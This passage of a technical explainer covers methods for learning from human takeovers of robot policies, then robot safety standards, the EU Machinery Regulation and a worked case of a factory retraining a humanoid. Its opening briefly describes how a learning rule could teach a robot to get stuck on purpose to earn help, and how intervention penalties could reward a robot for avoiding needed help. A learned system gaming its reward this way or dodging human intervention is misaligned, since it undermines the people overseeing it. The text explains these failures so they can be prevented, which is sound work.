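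Teegavarapu and colleagues' method gives a bonus to the person's corrections so that the robot explores in that direction. An ordinary learning rule would pass part of the bonus back to the steps before the takeover. With a bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the mistake that led the person to step in would gain 0.9, and the robot could learn to get stuck to get help. The method prevents this by keeping two value estimates and using the one without the bonus to judge future steps. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

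| Method | Steps before the takeover | The person's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius | No weight | Imitated |
| *RLIF* | Penalty at the moment of takeover | Used as experience, not as a model answer |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Fading penalty | Imitated |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | No penalty and no share of the bonus | Bonus, with some imitation |

Other methods let people intervene earlier or use the recorded takeovers differently. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator previews the planned motion in a headset and can take over before the error. Training then compares the rejected motion with the correction from the same position, so the robot never has to make the dangerous movement. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses recorded takeovers to build a trigger that must fire before each of them. This could produce a useful monitor, but a single needless takeover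 in the recordings could make it too sensitive.

*UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each human intervention and trains a module to step in instead. This kind of penalty saves people's time, but it can also reward a robot for going without help it should have had. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

Nearly all this evidence comes from robot arms, which a person can guide with a hand controller, but nobody can take over a humanoid's balance in mid-fall. Even for humanoids that only handle objects, *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as data of mixed quality, because controlling so many joints at once is difficult. For falls, it is more practical to use the logs to recreate the moments before a stop in simulation and retrain the policy there. Like any retrained policy, it then has to go back to the empty test area.

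## What standards and law require

Retraining a policy can have legal as well as technical consequences. The legal ones depend on the law, which is binding, and on standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, a robot that meets a standard cited in the Union's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The main standard for robots that have to balance is still a draft, so meeting it does not create this presumption.

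### Which standard fits which robot

Which standard applies depends on where the robot works and whether it can stay upright without power. For arms, the third edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public, and ISO 10218-2 covers their installation.

Existing standards don't adequately cover a humanoid in a factory, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industry. An ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots, because they are to have their own standard, ISO 25785-1.

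| Robot and workplace | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm in a factory | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Revised in 2025 |
| Driverless truck in a factory | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other wheeled robot in a factory, stable without power | New ISO standard for industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| Quadruped, humanoid or balancing wheeled robot in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
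| Service robot in a home or business | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; final draft of its replacement in June 2026 |

The committee draft of ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The standard would therefore cover a humanoid when it chooses its own route, but not when someone drives it entirely by joystick. A second part, on installing these robots, is to follow. The first part still needs a public enquiry and final approval, so it is very unlikely to be ready before the new European machinery rules apply in January 2027.

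By June 2026 ISO had registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for formal approval, so buyers of service robots should check which edition a certificate refers to.

### Starts and stops in the standards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and for protection against unexpected start-up. Another clause covers the start and restart interlock, which keeps a robot from moving again until someone resets it. The annex on ways to build the interlock is advisory, but the annex on measuring stopping time and distance is binding on manufacturers that claim to meet the standard. Other clauses cover setting the parameters of safety functions and monitoring limits for speed, stopping time and stopping distance. The edition also adds cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety.

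All these functions work whether or not the arm runs a learned policy. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and holds that only an application, which includes the tool, task and workplace, can be validated as collaborative. An arm sold for work near people therefore needs an assessment with the policy and gripper it will use.

ISO 13850 (2015), on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, on electrical equipment, apply to machinery in general. When a standard for one type of machine differs from them, the specific standard takes precedence for machines built to it. The general rule requires every emergency stop to end with the power off. For humanoids, ISO 25785-1 could instead permit a stop that keeps the robot standing under power, or require the robot to sit down before the power is cut. Until that standard is published, a manufacturer that chooses such a stop has to justify it through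 its own risk assessment.

### What the IEEE study group found missing

In September 2025 a study group of the engineering association IEEE reported on gaps in humanoid standards. Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), explains that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable by itself. The group calls stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deployment. It found no adequate way to classify humanoids by risk, measure their stability in changing surroundings, or judge how they interact with people physically and psychologically.

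The gap in stability standards also leaves a gap in stopping standards. For a robot that stays upright without power, a stop test can end when the motors lose power. For a humanoid, the test has to continue until the robot is at rest, because the fall may be the most dangerous part. The group's survey of more than 160 humanoid models gives an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 390 joules, nearly twice as much as the same drop of a 35-kilogram G1.

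The group proposes that ASTM take the lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division makes sense only if the three standards bodies work at the same pace. To judge whether a humanoid falls too often when pushed, a buyer needs both a test that every manufacturer runs the same way and a limit on how many falls are acceptable. The report only makes recommendations, so for now a buyer has to agree on both the test and the pass mark with the seller.

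### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give the date in the original text, 14 January 2027, which the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, gave the corrected date in August 2026, after the regulation's most recent amendment.

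The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A humanoid from a manufacturer's catalogue may not qualify, even in a university, because the exemption depends on the machine's design as well as its location. Exhibitors at trade fairs may show a robot that doesn't comply if a visible sign says so and they protect people during demonstrations.

Several provisions bear directly on starting and stopping:

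| Requirement | Consequence for a robot with a learned policy |
|---|---|
| A machine starts only when someone deliberately uses a control meant for this, including after any stoppage | Releasing the stop button must not restart the policy |
| If safety depends on the order of starting or stopping steps, devices must enforce that order | A written checklist may not be enough if a hanging robot accepts the command to walk |
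| A failure of power or communication must not create a hazard | A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails needs other protection |
| An emergency stop acts as quickly as possible without creating additional risks | Cutting power to a humanoid standing beside someone is hard to defend |
| A user must be able to test the safety functions | The manufacturer should supply a way to test a kneeling stop under load |

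As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may start or restart without a person's intervention if this creates no hazard. This exception and OSHA's similar rule suit a wheeled robot that pauses for pedestrians, but not a humanoid that has just fallen.

The regulation also distinguishes a normal stop, after which the motors lose power, from an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered and the machine monitors that it remains still. A humanoid could therefore stand under power during a pause in its work and sit down before a normal stop.

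The stopping rules above don't apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function", which complicates matters for walking robots. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay in place safely with any load, at any speed and on any floor or slope that the manufacturer allows. If it is remote-controlled, it must also stop automatically when it receives no valid signal within a set time. These rules suit a vehicle, which has brakes to stop its travel and separate motors for its tools. A humanoid uses the same legs to travel, balance and brace itself while lifting, and the regulation doesn't define where its travelling function ends.

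The European Union requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, but it accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective. The manufacturer then has to come as close as possible. This allows for humanoids, which a strict reading of the stability rules might seem to rule out. It also means that a stop acceptable in 2027 may no longer be acceptable once better ones are common.

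### Learning machines and their records

A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot that updates its policy while working therefore needs limits that the learning can't alter, which is another reason to keep the safety layer separate.

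The control system must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a self-evolving machine relies on safety software, the control system must also record the data behind safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Even a complete log of a G1's policy would take up only about 350 gigabytes over 2,000 working hours.

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned fallback controller that makes a humanoid kneel after someone presses the stop button probably performs a safety function, but a policy that moves an arm probably doesn't if a conventional safety controller protects people from the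 arm.

It is less clear whether a network that has stopped learning is self-evolving. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A fixed policy doesn't change during work, which favours the exemption. But nobody programmed its responses one by one, and the preamble justifies the stricter assessment partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, which are equally concerns with a fixed network. Exempting fixed networks is closer to the word "evolving", but a manufacturer that relies on one to protect people would be wise to ask a notified body before finishing the design.

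In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Machinery manufacturers will meet the technical requirements for high-risk AI through the Machinery Regulation instead of a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission still has to write those requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without them for about a year and a half, although its existing safety requirements also cover learned systems. EUROGIP points out that the benefit of the change depends on what the new requirements contain.

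The amendment also defines a safety component under the AI Act as one meant to protect people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A walking policy isn't meant to protect anyone, but its failure can make a humanoid fall on someone, so how the Commission treats such policies will matter more to makers of humanoids than to makers of robot arms.

### The United States and China

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. They must also follow the rules on guarding machines and locking out power. The 2025 edition of the American robot safety standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218. R15.06 is voluntary, but an inspector can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. Standards are more useful as evidence for robot arms than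 for humanoids, because no finished standard yet describes how a balancing robot should stop.

China's industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid standards in late 2025, and a framework that includes safety and ethics followed in early 2026. The framework mainly organises standards that committees still have to write. The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory Chinese national standard, and "GB/T" marks a recommended one. A certificate for a GB/T standard on a humanoid's joints, for example, doesn't show that the robot can stop without falling.

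### Machine learning in safety functions

The international guidance on this subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts uses of machine learning by how closely they are connected to a safety function, so the same policy can fall into different categories on different robots.

On an arm, a separate safety controller can keep the policy from affecting the safety function at all. On a humanoid, the walking policy can affect the stop indirectly, even if the stop has its own circuit and fallback controller, because the policy determines the robot's posture when the fallback takes over. Learned software affects the safety function most directly when a learned monitor or fallback makes the safety decision itself.

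The technical report also sorts the technology by whether engineers can justify it with existing methods. Existing functional-safety standards may be enough for a simple learned model that people can inspect fully. Other models need additional evidence, such as extra tests or a conventional monitor, and for some no known set of methods is enough. A deep network that controls balance is unlikely to be in the simple group. Another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts that are meant to provide requirements, guidance and examples. A team should check which parts have been published before citing them in a safety case.

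None of the published texts sets a test for what a learned policy does when it takes control of the motors. The rules on starting cover who may start a robot and when, but not how it must move in the first second. If an operator deliberately starts a policy on a hanging humanoid and it thrashes, that does not count as an unexpected start. The thrashing may still break the broader European rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but that rule specifies no starting postures, torque limit or number of trials. ISO 25785-1 could fill this gap for balancing robots. Until then, a team has to write its own start-up test and record why it chose the limits.

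### A factory retrains its humanoid

Suppose a factory in the European Union buys a humanoid in March 2027 to carry 10-kilogram boxes. A year later, the factory's engineers retrain the policy for 15-kilogram boxes. They don't change the stop circuit or the learned fallback controller that makes the robot kneel.

A factory that makes a "substantial modification" to a robot becomes its legal manufacturer. A software change can qualify, but only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain protective measures necessary. These measures are either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or additional measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength.

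| Finding | Is the factory now the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer planned for this retraining, and the factory stayed within its limits | No |
| The manufacturer did not plan for it, but the risk is no greater | No |
| The risk is greater, and the factory adds a scanner that requires changes to the safety control system | Yes, if the manufacturer had not planned for the retraining |
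| The robot falls more often, and the factory lowers its walking speed to prevent this | Unclear, because the lower speed may count as a measure to ensure stability |

The last row shows why humanoids are more likely than arms to cause this problem. An arm bolted to the floor rarely needs a new stability measure after retraining, but almost any measure to stop a humanoid from falling could count as one.

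To decide which row applies, the factory needs these documents:

- the instructions for use and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the robot meets the rules
- the manufacturer's written answer on whether it planned for this retraining, and within what limits
- a risk assessment that compares the old and new policies with the heavier box
- the hashes of both policies and their configurations, and the versions of the safety software
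- a signed test report

As after any retraining, the tests start again in the empty test area and continue through site acceptance to supervised work. In this case they should include starts from the usual handover postures, stops while the robot walks, lifts and kneels with a 15-kilogram box, a loss of communication, and a new measurement of the stopping distance. Nobody changed the software for the kneeling stop, but it needs particular attention because the fallback may never have been trained with a box that heavy. The factory's ordinary duties as an employer apply whatever the table shows.

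If the factory has become the manufacturer, it must also compile a technical file, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a new declaration and attach the CE mark. It must then keep the file and the declaration for at least ten years. If it also has to retrain the kneeling controller, it may need a notified body. One permitted procedure covers a single machine, which would suit a factory with one robot.

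The technical file may be the hardest part. The original manufacturer must keep a file for the authorities, but the regulation doesn't require it to give that file to customers, so the factory might have to document motors, circuits and software it did not design. Under the regulation, tests don't have to be repeated on unaffected machines in a larger assembly, but this may not help when a humanoid works alone.

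The regulation also doesn't specify how many trials or what confidence level is needed to show that a risk has increased, or who has the burden of proof. Suppose the old policy had no falls in 300 trials and the new one has three in 300. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen under the new policy about one time in eight. The factory can't conclude from these trials that the risk has grown, and it has even less basis for concluding that it hasn't. It is safer to treat the risk as greater until further trials show otherwise.

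A factory that expects to retrain its robot often can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the manufacturer, before buying, to state in the instructions which retraining is planned for. The instructions would also set limits on load and speed and list the tests to pass after each update. The manufacturer would have to cover those updates in its own risk assessment, so it may charge for this or refuse. It helps to learn of a refusal before the purchase, because without such instructions every later update could raise the same legal question.
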